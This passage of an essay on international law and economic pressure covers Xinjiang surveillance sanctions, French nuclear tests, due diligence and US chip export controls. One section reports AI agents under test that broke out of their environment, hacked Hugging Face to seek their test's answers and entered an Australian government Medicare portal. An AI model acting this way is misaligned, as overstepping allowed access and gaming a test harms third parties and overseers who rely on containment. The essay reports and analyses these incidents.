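In 2021 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told the UN Human Rights Council that "Xinjiang-related issues are in essence about countering violent terrorism and separatism". Riots in the regional capital in 2009 killed nearly 200 people, most of them from China's Han majority, and Uyghur attackers killed dozens more in several cities from 2013. Some Uyghurs also joined armed groups in Syria and Afghanistan. The government says it has broken up 1,588 violent gangs since 2014 and that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attack since 2016. China's embassy in London said the centres existed to prevent terrorism and guaranteed their trainees' personal freedom.

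Attacks may well have fallen, though outsiders cannot check the figures. But the measures went far beyond people likely to commit violence. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) found that the official signs of extremism included refusing to watch television and having an "irregular" beard. Detaining people for such reasons would be hard to justify even if a few had been dangerous.

China also says that foreigners are interfering in its internal affairs. This argument is weak in law. China has joined treaties against torture and racial discrimination, and OHCHR adds that no state may lawfully practise arbitrary detention, so these are not matters China may decide freely under the test in the Nicaragua judgment. After the 2026 import bans, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "economic coercion", according to Anadolu's *China condemns US sanctions on firms added to 'Uyghur forced labor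 list'* (2026). But the court in Nicaragua treated even a full trade embargo as compatible with the customary rule against intervention.

China answered the March 2021 sanctions within hours by sanctioning ten Europeans and four institutions, and soon added British, Canadian and American targets. Many of those targeted were legislators or scholars who had criticised its policy, including Adrian Zenz, a German researcher who studies the camps. The European Parliament then refused to ratify an investment agreement with China while its members were under sanctions. China lifted its sanctions on members of the European Parliament in April 2025 and on serving British parliamentarians in January 2026.

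China has also made retaliation easier. Its 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law lets it penalise people and organisations that help carry out foreign sanctions. In 2025 it added the American owner of Calvin Klein to its Unreliable Entity List after accusing the company of boycotting Xinjiang cotton. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that draft rules on trade secrets, published that October, would allow many of the same penalties.

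Other governments took sides at the United Nations. In July 2019, 22 states, mostly Western, signed a letter urging China to end mass detention in Xinjiang. Days later, 37 states sent a letter praising China's human rights record and its counter-terrorism measures. Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Pakistan signed the second letter, and no Muslim-majority country signed the first. In October 2022, 50 states backed a statement criticising China and 66 backed one supporting it. That month the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, not to debate the OHCHR assessment.

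The number of signatures on the letters is poor evidence of what happened in Xinjiang, because many of China's supporters borrow money from it or fear similar scrutiny, and most of its critics are American allies. But the letters do show that the sanctioning governments cannot claim to act for the whole world.

### Effects on the companies and on policy

Hikvision's annual revenue rose despite the Entity List restrictions, from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024, and ChinaTechNews still calls it the world's largest supplier of video surveillance equipment. But its profit was no higher in 2024 than in 2019, and it had to stockpile parts and find Chinese suppliers. It might have grown faster without the restrictions.

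Smaller firms had more trouble. SenseTime had to postpone its share sale in December 2021 when Washington barred Americans from investing in it, though it completed the sale within weeks. Foreign partners also became wary. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology reviewed a joint project with SenseTime days after Washington put the company on its export blacklist in 2019 (WorldECR 2019). Publicity had already had some effect by then. In February 2019 the American company Thermo Fisher announced that it would stop supplying DNA sequencers to the Xinjiang police.

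The effect on policy is harder to judge. In December 2019, two months after the listing, Xinjiang's governor announced that everyone in the training centres had "graduated". OHCHR could not confirm that the centres had closed, and found signs that the authorities were sending more people to prison, and for longer. In April 2022 China approved two international conventions against forced labour, which the European Union had pressed for in the investment talks. But according to WorldECR's *UN OHCHR on China* (2024), OHCHR said in August 2024 that it understood that "many problematic laws and policies remain in place". Foreign pressure may have hastened the end of the most visible camps. The government may also have decided that the camps had served their purpose.

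Similar systems continued to spread. A document from January 2020 shows that CETC built a platform of the same name for about $43 million in Yinchuan, the capital of a region where many Hui, another Muslim minority, live. The United States had restricted exports to CETC in 2018 on national-security grounds. Abroad, Chinese companies were already supplying AI surveillance to 63 countries in 2019, according to a count by the political scientist Steven Feldstein. The Entity List restricts what Americans may sell to these companies, but it does not stop other countries from buying their products.

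### Walzer's exceptions and Luban's standard

The evidence from Xinjiang falls just short of Walzer's exceptions for massacre, enslavement and mass expulsion. Mass surveillance and detention fall outside them. Forced labour comes closer, but OHCHR found only that the labour schemes may involve elements of coercion. The birth figures are more alarming. Xinjiang's birth rate fell from 15.88 per thousand people in 2017 to 8.14 in 2019, and in 2018 doctors there performed 243 sterilisations per 100,000 people, compared with 32 nationally. OHCHR found credible signs that officials were coercing women. The United States has called the treatment of the Uyghurs genocide since January 2021. OHCHR did not use that word, but concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

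But Walzer protects states for the sake of a people's common life, and that reason counts against the Chinese government here. China has restricted the Uyghurs' religion and the use of their language in schools, and satellite images show that a pilgrimage shrine near the city of Hotan has disappeared. The government can hardly appeal to communal integrity while it dismantles the Uyghurs' community. If the Uyghurs are a separate people, constant surveillance leaves them almost no chance of making the headway that Walzer requires of secessionists.

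The abuses in Xinjiang clearly meet Luban's standard, since OHCHR found arbitrary detention on a large scale and considers the reports of torture credible. But no war against a nuclear power over Xinjiang could be proportionate, so both views rule out force. Both allow the measures that governments took. Even Walzer objects to economic pressure mainly when it dictates a country's constitution, and China could release the detainees and shut down the platform without changing its constitution.

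Nobody can ask the Uyghurs in Xinjiang whether they want sanctions. Exile groups have campaigned for sanctions, but they have a weaker claim to speak for people at home than the ANC had, because they cannot organise in Xinjiang.

### Whether the measures reach the wrongdoers

The sanctions on police bureaus and senior officials are well aimed, because they ran the detentions. The evidence against the companies varies in strength. Hikvision, a CETC subsidiary, won a contract in 2017 to supply equipment for the platform. The evidence about Megvii is weaker. Human Rights Watch first reported that the police app used Megvii's face-recognition code, then issued a correction saying that the code did not work and that Megvii seemed not to have collaborated on the app. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave one general reason for all 28 listings and published no evidence about individual companies.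 A refusal to sell needs less proof than a criminal penalty, but a company still needs to know the specific accusation against it to be able to answer it.

The import ban reaches much further. Of the companies added in 2026, four were accused of working with the Xinjiang authorities to recruit, move or receive Uyghurs and other persecuted groups, according to insider.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek report based on Reuters. Most of the others had bought raw materials from Xinjiang or from organisations linked to the labour schemes. The ban can also put Uyghurs who took their jobs freely out of work.

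Defenders of the ban usually argue that nobody can tell free labour from forced labour in Xinjiang. Inspectors cannot work there safely, and OHCHR mentions reported threats against staff who tried to check supply chains for foreign companies. This is a reasonable ground for presuming that the goods were made with forced labour, but it makes innocent workers suffer for their government's secrecy. Still, the ban closes one foreign market to their employers and does not cut off the region's food or medicine.

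### Selective enforcement

China's defenders object that Western governments tolerate similar surveillance elsewhere, and there is much truth in this. Feldstein's 2019 survey found that about half of advanced democracies used AI surveillance and that American companies supplied it to 32 countries. Amnesty International has documented Israel's use of face recognition to restrict Palestinians' movement in the occupied West Bank, but the United States has not sanctioned Israel's government for it.

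American policy on Xinjiang has also depended on other interests. Trump said in 2020 that he had held back sanctions on Chinese officials because he was in the middle of a trade deal. In 2023 the Biden administration removed a Chinese police forensic institute from the Entity List, where it had been placed over Xinjiang, in return for Chinese help against fentanyl. In 2026 a State Department spokesman said the import ban also served to level the playing field for American companies, as Gökmen reports.

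States can use similar technology without committing similar wrongs. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that surveillance can erode democracies too, but says that their courts, press and privacy laws help to expose and check it. No democracy has used such a system to intern hundreds of thousands of people. The comparison embarrasses Western governments more when an allied government uses AI to control people who cannot vote it out.

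According to the philosopher G. A. Cohen, critics can lose the standing to condemn an act if they have done something similar or share responsibility for it. Tolerating an ally's abuses doesn't quite fit either description, though selling the ally its equipment comes close to sharing responsibility. Selective enforcement by itself mainly damages credibility. A driver caught speeding has still broken the law, even if the police let others go. But if the police only ever stop members of a rival family, the driver can fairly complain that they are pursuing a feud. Likewise, a government that punished only its rivals for surveillance would lose some of its standing to punish, as well as its credibility.

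This objection is weakest against export controls. A state needs no special standing to end its own part in a wrong, so the United States could properly stop its companies from supplying the Xinjiang police, regardless of what it tolerated in Israel. Asset freezes and import bans are more open to the objection because they penalise other people's conduct. Credibility also matters in practice, because if Beijing expects Washington to lift sanctions in return for help with drugs, or to keep them for commercial reasons, it has little incentive to change its policy in Xinjiang. Washington has occasionally applied the same kind of penalty to a company from a friendly country. In November 2021 it put NSO Group, an Israeli firm whose spyware governments had used against journalists and dissidents, on the same Entity List as Hikvision.

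## French nuclear tests and the duty not to endanger other countries

Between 1966 and 1996, France carried out 193 nuclear tests at Moruroa and Fangataufa, two atolls in French Polynesia. The tests took place on French territory and France did not mean to attack anyone. But unlike the surveillance in Xinjiang, which harmed people inside China, the tests also endangered people in other countries. Several much weaker countries tried to stop the programme.

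### Fallout and the court cases of 1973

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, but France did not sign. It said it needed its own nuclear deterrent and that the fallout was too slight to hurt anybody. Winds carried small amounts of fallout as far as Australia, New Zealand and South America, where nobody could identify a particular person it had made ill. French Polynesians, who had little influence over decisions in Paris, were much closer. In 2021 researchers estimated that about 110,000 of them, nearly the whole population at the time, may have received doses high enough to qualify for compensation under French law.

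Australia and New Zealand each sued France at the International Court of Justice on 9 May 1973. Australia argued that fallout arriving without its consent took away its right to decide whether its people should be exposed to artificial radiation. This claim did not rest on proof of illness. It is close to Walzer's idea of communal integrity, used here against the state that creates the danger.

The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* records that France considered that the court manifestly lacked jurisdiction, filed no pleadings and did not attend the hearings. On 22 June the judges issued an interim order that France should avoid tests causing fallout on Australian or New Zealand territory until they had decided the case. France began its next series of tests in July.

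New Zealand had meanwhile sent a frigate, the *Otago*, to international waters near Moruroa with a cabinet minister on board. A second frigate, the *Canterbury*, relieved it, and each crew watched a test. The prime minister, Norman Kirk, wanted the ships to draw the world's attention to the tests as silent witnesses, and they did not try to obstruct anything. Trade unions in Australia and New Zealand refused to handle French ships and mail, and Peru broke off diplomatic relations with France.

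In June 1974 the office of the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, announced that France would be ready to test underground once that summer's series was over, and other French statements confirmed this. That December the International Court of Justice held that these public statements legally bound France to stop atmospheric testing. According to the court's summary, Australia had in effect achieved its objective, so there was nothing left to decide. The court therefore never ruled on whether the tests had been unlawful.

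### The Rainbow Warrior

France continued to test underground. In July 1985 the environmental group Greenpeace was preparing to sail its ship, the *Rainbow Warrior*, to Moruroa in protest. French secret agents sank it in Auckland harbour with two bombs, killing a photographer, Fernando Pereira. France did not admit responsibility until September. New Zealand police caught two of the agents, who pleaded guilty to manslaughter and received ten-year sentences.

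France then used trade to get its agents back. It held up some imports from New Zealand, including lambs' brains, and New Zealand feared that France would also block its butter sales to the European Community, on which many of its farmers depended. The two governments asked the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, to settle the dispute. In 1986 he ruled that France must apologise, pay 7 million dollars and stop opposing the butter imports. In return, New Zealand had to hand over the agents, who would spend three years on a French military base on the atoll of Hao. France took both home early. In 1990 an arbitral tribunal found that France had broken the agreement, but did not order it to return them to Hao.

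Economic pressure favours the country with the larger market, even when that country is in the wrong. Governments that object to a powerful state's AI programme should expect economic retaliation, such as the counter-sanctions China imposed when other governments sanctioned it over Xinjiang.

### The boycotts of 1995

President François Mitterrand suspended French testing in 1992. In May 1995, when governments extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, France agreed to exercise "utmost restraint" in testing, according to The Lawyer's *Nuclear Testing. TIMETABLE OF EVENTS*. A month later France's new president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight more tests. New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen its old case against France. The judges refused because the 1974 judgment had dealt only with atmospheric tests.

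Consumers in many countries stopped buying French wine and food. Australia excluded the French aircraft maker Dassault from a defence contract, and France recalled its ambassador from Canberra. In Tahiti, protesters rioted and set fire to the airport. Chirac ended the series in January 1996, after six tests. France then signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests and dismantled the Polynesian sites.

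### What moved France

Foreign pressure probably hastened France's decisions to move its nuclear tests underground and later to end them, but France kept its nuclear weapons both times. By 1974 its engineers were ready to test underground, so it could stop spreading fallout and still build its bombs. When Chirac announced a new series of tests in 1995, he said that it would be the last and that it would provide data for simulating explosions by computer. The boycotts may explain why he stopped two tests short of the limit he had set. France's opponents did best when it had a safer way to get most of what it wanted, and the same may be true with a government that thinks AI is vital to its security.

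The methods these weaker countries used are easy to defend. A lawsuit, a ship watching from international waters and a refusal to buy wine did not interfere with France's constitution and did its people little harm, though the boycotts hurt some winegrowers who had nothing to do with the tests. Australia could also be accused of hypocrisy, because it had let Britain explode nuclear weapons on Australian soil in the 1950s. But by 1973 it had joined the 1963 treaty, and so had accepted the limit it wanted France to observe.

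### From Trail Smelter to due diligence

The legal duty behind the protests goes back to a dispute over a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia. In the 1920s and 1930s the smelter sent sulphur dioxide across the border into Washington state, where it damaged crops and forests. Canada agreed to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, to cause serious injury by fumes in another country. The victim had to prove the injury by "clear and convincing evidence". Canada paid compensation, and the tribunal ordered the smelter to monitor and limit its fumes but did not close it.

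Lawyers call this the no-harm rule. The arbitrators dealt with damage that had already happened, but later courts turned the rule into a duty to prevent harm. A state must show due diligence, which means taking the steps a careful government would take to prevent significant harm it can foresee. A government that takes those steps may still have an accident without breaking the law.

The duty covers harm by private companies as well as by the state's own agencies. In a 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that states must use all means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate, which in practice requires them to regulate polluting firms (*Climate Justice after the ICJ*, E-International Relations, 2025). Advisory opinions do not bind states, but they carry considerable weight.

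Applying a rule about fumes to software takes an analogy, but not a wild one. The same court held in 1949 that no state may knowingly let its territory be used for acts against the rights of other states, and it did not confine this to pollution. An essay in Just Security, an American law journal, says that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow the development or deployment of AI agents on their territory. (An agent here is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as browsing, writing code and running it.)

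### Precaution

In 1973 France and its critics disagreed about whether the fallout was dangerous. The precautionary principle addresses this kind of dispute. In the standard version, from the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) describe in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* how far courts have accepted the precautionary principle. In 2011 an international chamber on seabed mining said that due diligence requires precaution wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the evidence is insufficient. The European Court of Human Rights relied on the principle in 2009 when it found that Romania had failed to properly assess an industrial plant's risks and to inform the public about them. But in 2006 a World Trade Organization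 panel noted that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised precaution as a general rule of law.

The principle would be strongest if it required the state running a programme to prove that the programme was safe. Judge Christopher Weeramantry argued for this in his dissent from the 1995 decision not to reopen New Zealand's case, on the grounds that the state creating a danger often holds most of the information about it. This also fits AI laboratories, whose most capable systems outsiders may never have seen. However, the International Court of Justice said in 2010, in a dispute about pulp mills on the Uruguay River, that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty it was applying.

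### Counter-measures

A state harmed by another's breach of international law may respond with counter-measures. Until the other state complies, it might, for example, suspend an aviation agreement that it would otherwise have to honour. The usual statement of the rules is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, completed in 2001.

The injured state must first call on the other to comply. It must then give notice of what it plans to do and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. The measures must be in proportion to the injury and reversible as far as possible, and must end once the other state complies. They may not violate fundamental human rights or involve force. Each state judges for itself whether it has been wronged, so if force were allowed, two governments that each thought the other at fault could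 end up at war. A government that wants to bomb a foreign programme has to justify it as self-defence, as Israel and the United States did when they attacked nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran.

The commission left open whether countries that have not been injured may join in counter-measures, and states disagree. Estonia said in 2019 that states may take counter-measures together against hostile cyber operations, and France said the same year that they may not. Russia had not attacked most of the countries that froze its central bank's reserves in 2022, but those countries seldom described the freeze as a counter-measure.

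A government often does not need this doctrine. It may always respond with retorsion, meaning acts that are unfriendly but lawful, such as recalling an ambassador or buying aircraft elsewhere, provided that no treaty forbids them. It does not have to prove that the other state has broken the law, so retorsion suits a dispute in which the danger is real but the breach is doubtful.

### The AI agents that broke into foreign systems

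Until 2026 the idea that an AI test in one country could harm another was mostly a forecast. That July, agents that the American company OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test. About 700 agents took part, and according to KultureGeek's *La cyberattaque IA d’OpenAI a visé plusieurs groupes*, they took more than 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Most of these failed, but the agents gained administrator rights on several internal systems.

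Hindustan Times' *Why AI needs universal accountability* stresses that no human ordered the attack on Hugging Face, and that Hugging Face detected it and reported it to the police before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Pierre Delcher, a threat researcher at the security company HarfangLab, told the French magazine Alliancy in *Cyberattaque contre Hugging Face* that OpenAI was responsible all the same. He pointed out that OpenAI had called the system "highly isolated" even though it was connected to the internet.

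It is hard to say how much of that harm crossed a border, because Hugging Face is a Franco-American company, as Cryptoast's *Des modèles IA d'OpenAI s'échappent de leur environnement de test* notes. An earlier break-in, discovered later, is a clearer case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails that the Australian government released to parliament. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get unpublished data from one Australian agency. It then hacked into a portal where another agency, Services Australia, publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. It read program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

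OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August. On 10 September it sent an email to a public mailbox for security tips, where nobody read it until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

### How Australia responded

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach while attending the UN General Assembly in New York. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it, and that he had told its chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern" (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologised on 29 September (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

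In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of AI. It plans a regulator that can test AI models and fine companies, and it is considering a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. It has also agreed to consider compulsory reporting of incidents, but the review did not create a duty to report, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

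In public, Albanese complained about OpenAI but did not accuse the United States of breaching a duty to Australia. That was probably sensible, since the damage was slight and Australia depends on the United States for its defence. It also meant that the first known break-in of this kind at a government agency led to no legal claim between states.

On 21 September, before the breach became public, Australia and about twenty other signatories, including the European Union, called for controls on the most advanced AI. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that Britain did not sign, though its government is considering a law on reporting serious incidents. Three days later the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for AI accidents, but they agreed on no common rules. Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, welcomes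 the hotline as a minimum that rivals can accept.

### Did the United States breach its duty of care?

Australia would have had difficulty showing that the United States broke the no-harm rule in June. A private company ran the test, so the break-in was not an act of the American state. The United States could still be at fault if a careful government would have prevented it. dcod.ch's *Agents IA : OpenAI détaille la compromission de Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's hacking tests had produced warning signs since May and the company carried on despite internal alerts. But this is not evidence that officials in Washington knew about the warning signs. The harm, a few program files and some aggregate statistics, also falls well short of the serious injury that the Trail Smelter arbitrators required.

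The American government can no longer say that it could not have foreseen a break-in like this. Australia would have a strong claim if the government still let companies test hacking agents with an internet connection and no outside checks, and an agent shut down a hospital's computers in Melbourne. Precautions would also have been easy, since companies can download the data a test needs beforehand and then disconnect the machines. Testing hacking agents online resembles testing bombs in the atmosphere in that there is a safer way to learn most of the same things.

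### Does international law already oblige states to regulate AI?

Druzin and his colleagues make a much larger claim, that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. In their view, precaution has become a general principle of international law, and the right to life requires governments to act against threats to life before anyone dies, including threats from private companies. They rely on human rights law partly because courts and committees already exist that can hear human rights complaints, while it may be hard to find a court with jurisdiction under other areas of law.

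Druzin and his colleagues claim only that the chance of human extinction from AI is above zero and that the loss would be irreversible. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Critics such as the legal scholar John McGinnis reply that AI's benefits are certain and its existential risks are speculative, so regulation should wait until governments know more. Druzin and his colleagues answer that even Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

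A case from French Polynesia is an awkward precedent for the argument from the right to life. In 1995 several residents complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that Chirac's nuclear tests threatened their lives. The committee rejected the complaint in 1996 because the residents had not shown that they faced a real threat, even though they lived in the territory where France was testing and France had already announced the explosions. Someone worried about an AI system that nobody has built yet would find it even harder to show such a threat.

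Foreigners face a further obstacle, because human-rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's jurisdiction. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear a climate complaint by six young people from Portugal against 32 other countries, ruling that they were outside those countries' jurisdiction. The right to life is therefore a better basis for objecting to danger a state creates at home, while the no-harm rule is more useful when the danger is to people in other countries.

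In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh, formerly the US State Department's chief lawyer, and Walton (2026) argue that technology executives' warnings call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Such warnings also matter under existing law, because due diligence depends on what a government could foresee. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. A government cannot easily call the danger unforeseeable when people working at its own country's companies say this. But an insider's estimate about future systems does not prove that any particular programme is dangerous today.

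### From a disputed risk to a breach

Even if states have a duty to regulate AI, other countries can take counter-measures only once a state has breached it. Under the commission's articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs. That works reasonably well for a smelter, because the victim can sue over damaged crops and protect future harvests. If the event is the permanent loss of control over an AI system, other countries would gain the right to respond too late for it to be useful.

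A foreign government could avoid this problem by making a more limited claim, that the state failed to assess the risk. In 2015 the International Court of Justice ruled on a road that Costa Rica had built along a river on its border with Nicaragua. Nicaragua failed to prove that the road had caused significant harm, but the court still held that Costa Rica had broken international law, because the project carried a risk of significant harm and Costa Rica had not assessed its environmental effects beforehand. By analogy, a foreign government would have to show that the risk from an AI programme was plausible and serious enough for a careful state to investigate, and that nobody had properly done so. It would not have to show that the programme had a 10 per cent, or even a 1 per cent, chance of causing disaster.

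A breach of this kind justifies only a limited response. In the road case, the judges declared that Nicaragua was right but awarded it no money. A country might suspend some treaty benefit, in proportion to the breach, until the other state carried out an assessment and shared the results. It could not lawfully wreck the laboratory's computers or insist that the laboratory close for good. If the country was wrong about the breach, its own measures would be unlawful.

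Suppose the state running the programme does everything properly. It orders an independent assessment, consults its neighbours, concludes that the chance of catastrophe is one in 100,000 and goes ahead, but its neighbours' experts put the chance at one in 1,000. Under present law the state has probably not breached any obligation, and the neighbours are not allowed to take counter-measures, even though the programme is indefensible on their own figures. Shifting the burden of proof, as Weeramantry wanted, would help them. But it would let any government obstruct a rival's technology by calling it unproven, and Druzin and his colleagues concede that a reversed burden does not yet have enough international support.

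Precaution is more useful as a defence for countries that restrict AI at home. World Trade Organization judges have held that a government may base health measures on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. By the same reasoning, a country could probably refuse to admit an AI product even if many experts consider it safe. The argument does not apply to a system that a foreign laboratory trains but never sells.

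A threatened country would also struggle to repeat the lawsuits of 1973. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction during the Nicaragua case, and China does not accept it either. Even winning might not help much. Browne (2026) recalls in *China’s maritime playbook for AI* that the Philippines won an arbitration against China over the South China Sea in 2016, but China dismissed the ruling as a scrap of paper and put more pressure on its neighbours.

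The remaining option is retorsion, which works better when several countries act together. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal for medium-sized countries to make access to their combined markets depend on safety tests and independent audits. A rule about products alone would have missed the agent that entered the Medicare portal, because it was an internal system that OpenAI was not selling in Australia. The condition would have to cover how a company tests its systems in its home country, and the company would have to want Australian customers enough to accept it.

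## Chip export controls on China and bills that tie exports to AI safety laws

Medium-sized countries would have to rely on their power as buyers. The United States has more power as a seller, because American companies design most of the world's AI chips. Since October 2022 it has barred the sale of the best chips to China, mainly to stay ahead of China's armed forces and industry. Two bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would also use export controls to make other countries regulate AI or give up superintelligence.

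### The controls since 2022

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences to export to China the chips that train large AI models and the equipment to make them. It revised the rules a year later. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the revision covered less powerful chips and more kinds of equipment, and extended licensing to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from getting round the rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited exports to all but 18 countries, but no administration enforced it.

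The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. In 2025 it demanded licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the rules, and then changed its mind. In January 2026 it opened the way for sales of a much stronger chip, the H200. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications case by case, where before they had presumed they would refuse. Among other things, the exporter has to certify that:

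- the sale will not delay any order from an American customer
- shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of what American customers have received
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely
- an independent American laboratory will check the chips before they leave the country

An exporter does not have to show that the buyer tests its AI models for dangerous abilities or could keep control of them.

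Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries' data centres. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate that rented computing could supply a quarter of China's total computing power by the end of 2026. Since 16 November, the bureau has also required suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

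Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of such chips. A rule aimed only at the most dangerous training could therefore have set a much higher threshold, although a low threshold makes it harder to split a large training run among many small sites.

### Military danger, rights abuse, theft and commercial lead

In 2022, officials' main reason for the controls was that the chips could help to modernise China's armed forces. Barik reports in *Why US is tightening AI chip restrictions amid the Nvidia-China controversy* that they again mentioned advanced weapons and cyber-espionage in November 2026. These are dangers to other countries, but they come from what China might do on purpose. Governments have long refused to help arm a possible enemy, without having to show that its laboratories are careless. Controls imposed for this reason also give China no incentive to make its programme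 safer, because a well-controlled AI system would be at least as useful to an army as an unreliable one.

The Commerce Department also mentioned human rights abuses in 2022, and in 2019 it gave them as its reason for blacklisting companies linked to surveillance in Xinjiang. Sen. Banks (2026) describes a Senate bill that would require the department to certify that chip buyers will not support the surveillance, military, intelligence or hacking work of foreign adversaries. Of the reasons for the controls, rights abuse fits the human-rights standard best, but it justifies refusing chips only to the police and the companies that equip them, not to users such as hospitals.

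Theft became an issue on 22 July 2026, when US officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling Fable 5, a leading Anthropic model. Distillation means training one model on another's answers to give it similar abilities at much lower cost. Shafaqna (2026), a news site, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the government was considering sanctions. In November, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue said that Moonshot and three other Chinese companies had trained their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not let China buy.

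If the July accusation is true, Anthropic has a fair complaint, but it is a commercial one that would be just as fair if Kimi K3 were harmless. Copying matters for safety because a copy may acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, such as a refusal to help make weapons. A government worried about this would demand that Moonshot add safeguards and let somebody test them, which is different from demanding that it stop copying.

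All of these measures reflect a wish for a commercial and technological lead. The bureau's January 2026 rule cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority". A Senate amendment (Congressional Record, 2025) would have restricted sales of less advanced chips to countries of concern while American buyers were waiting for the same chips. When Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales, he said the US government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds. A country may compete to stay ahead, but a rival's skill at making AI does not remove its protection from outside interference.

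One argument for chip controls is that an American lead makes AI development safer. *Silicon Borders*, in The Cairo Review, describes a lead of a few years as a "cushion" that lets American companies develop AI carefully, whereas a close race pushes everybody to think about short-term gains and neglect harms. This could justify slowing a rival down even if the rival was no more reckless than anyone else, but only if the leader uses its lead to be more careful. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that Trump has said the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China. If American companies go as fast as they can regardless of their lead, holding China back makes nobody much safer.

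Nothing in the January or November rules suggests that the United States would relax the controls if Chinese laboratories became the most careful in the world.

### Declining to trade

US export controls stop Nvidia from selling chips it wants to sell. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, repeatedly argued that selling more chips to China would benefit the United States. Defenders of the controls often compare them to a shopkeeper turning a customer away, which is usually not coercion because the customer had no right to the goods. But that comparison relies on the seller's freedom to refuse, and the controls restrict the seller's freedom. The government has to claim instead that citizens can decide together what their country's industry will help to build. That is a reasonable claim for a democracy to make, but it needs a better justification than ownership of the chips.

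Whether a refusal to sell is coercive also depends on its purpose. The political scientist Daniel Drezner defines economic coercion as disrupting trade, or threatening to, unless the target gives in to "an articulated demand". Székely (2024), in *Export Restrictions in the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum Computing*, quotes this definition and thinks the American chip controls clearly meet it. That seems doubtful, because Washington has never told China what it could do to get the chips. The controls are closer to an arms embargo, which can succeed without changing a government's mind. A refusal becomes coercive by Drezner's definition when the seller adds a condition, but the condition also makes the refusal easier to bear because it gives the buyer a way to end it.

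Refusing to sell unless a condition is met may be a threat or an offer. In a 1969 essay on coercion, Nozick imagined a drug dealer who normally sells to an addict for money, but one day says he will supply the drugs only if the addict beats somebody up. This is a threat, because it is worse for the addict than the usual sale. If the police had arrested the usual dealer and a stranger then proposed the same bargain, it would be an offer. By this test, a safety condition on American chips in 2022 would have been a threat, because Chinese companies had bought them freely for years. In 2026 it might be an offer, because those companies can no longer buy the best chips. But Nozick thought that what people are morally entitled to expect also matters, not only what usually happens. If nobody has a duty to supply a programme that endangers others, ending the supply takes nothing from the programme's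 owners that they were entitled to.

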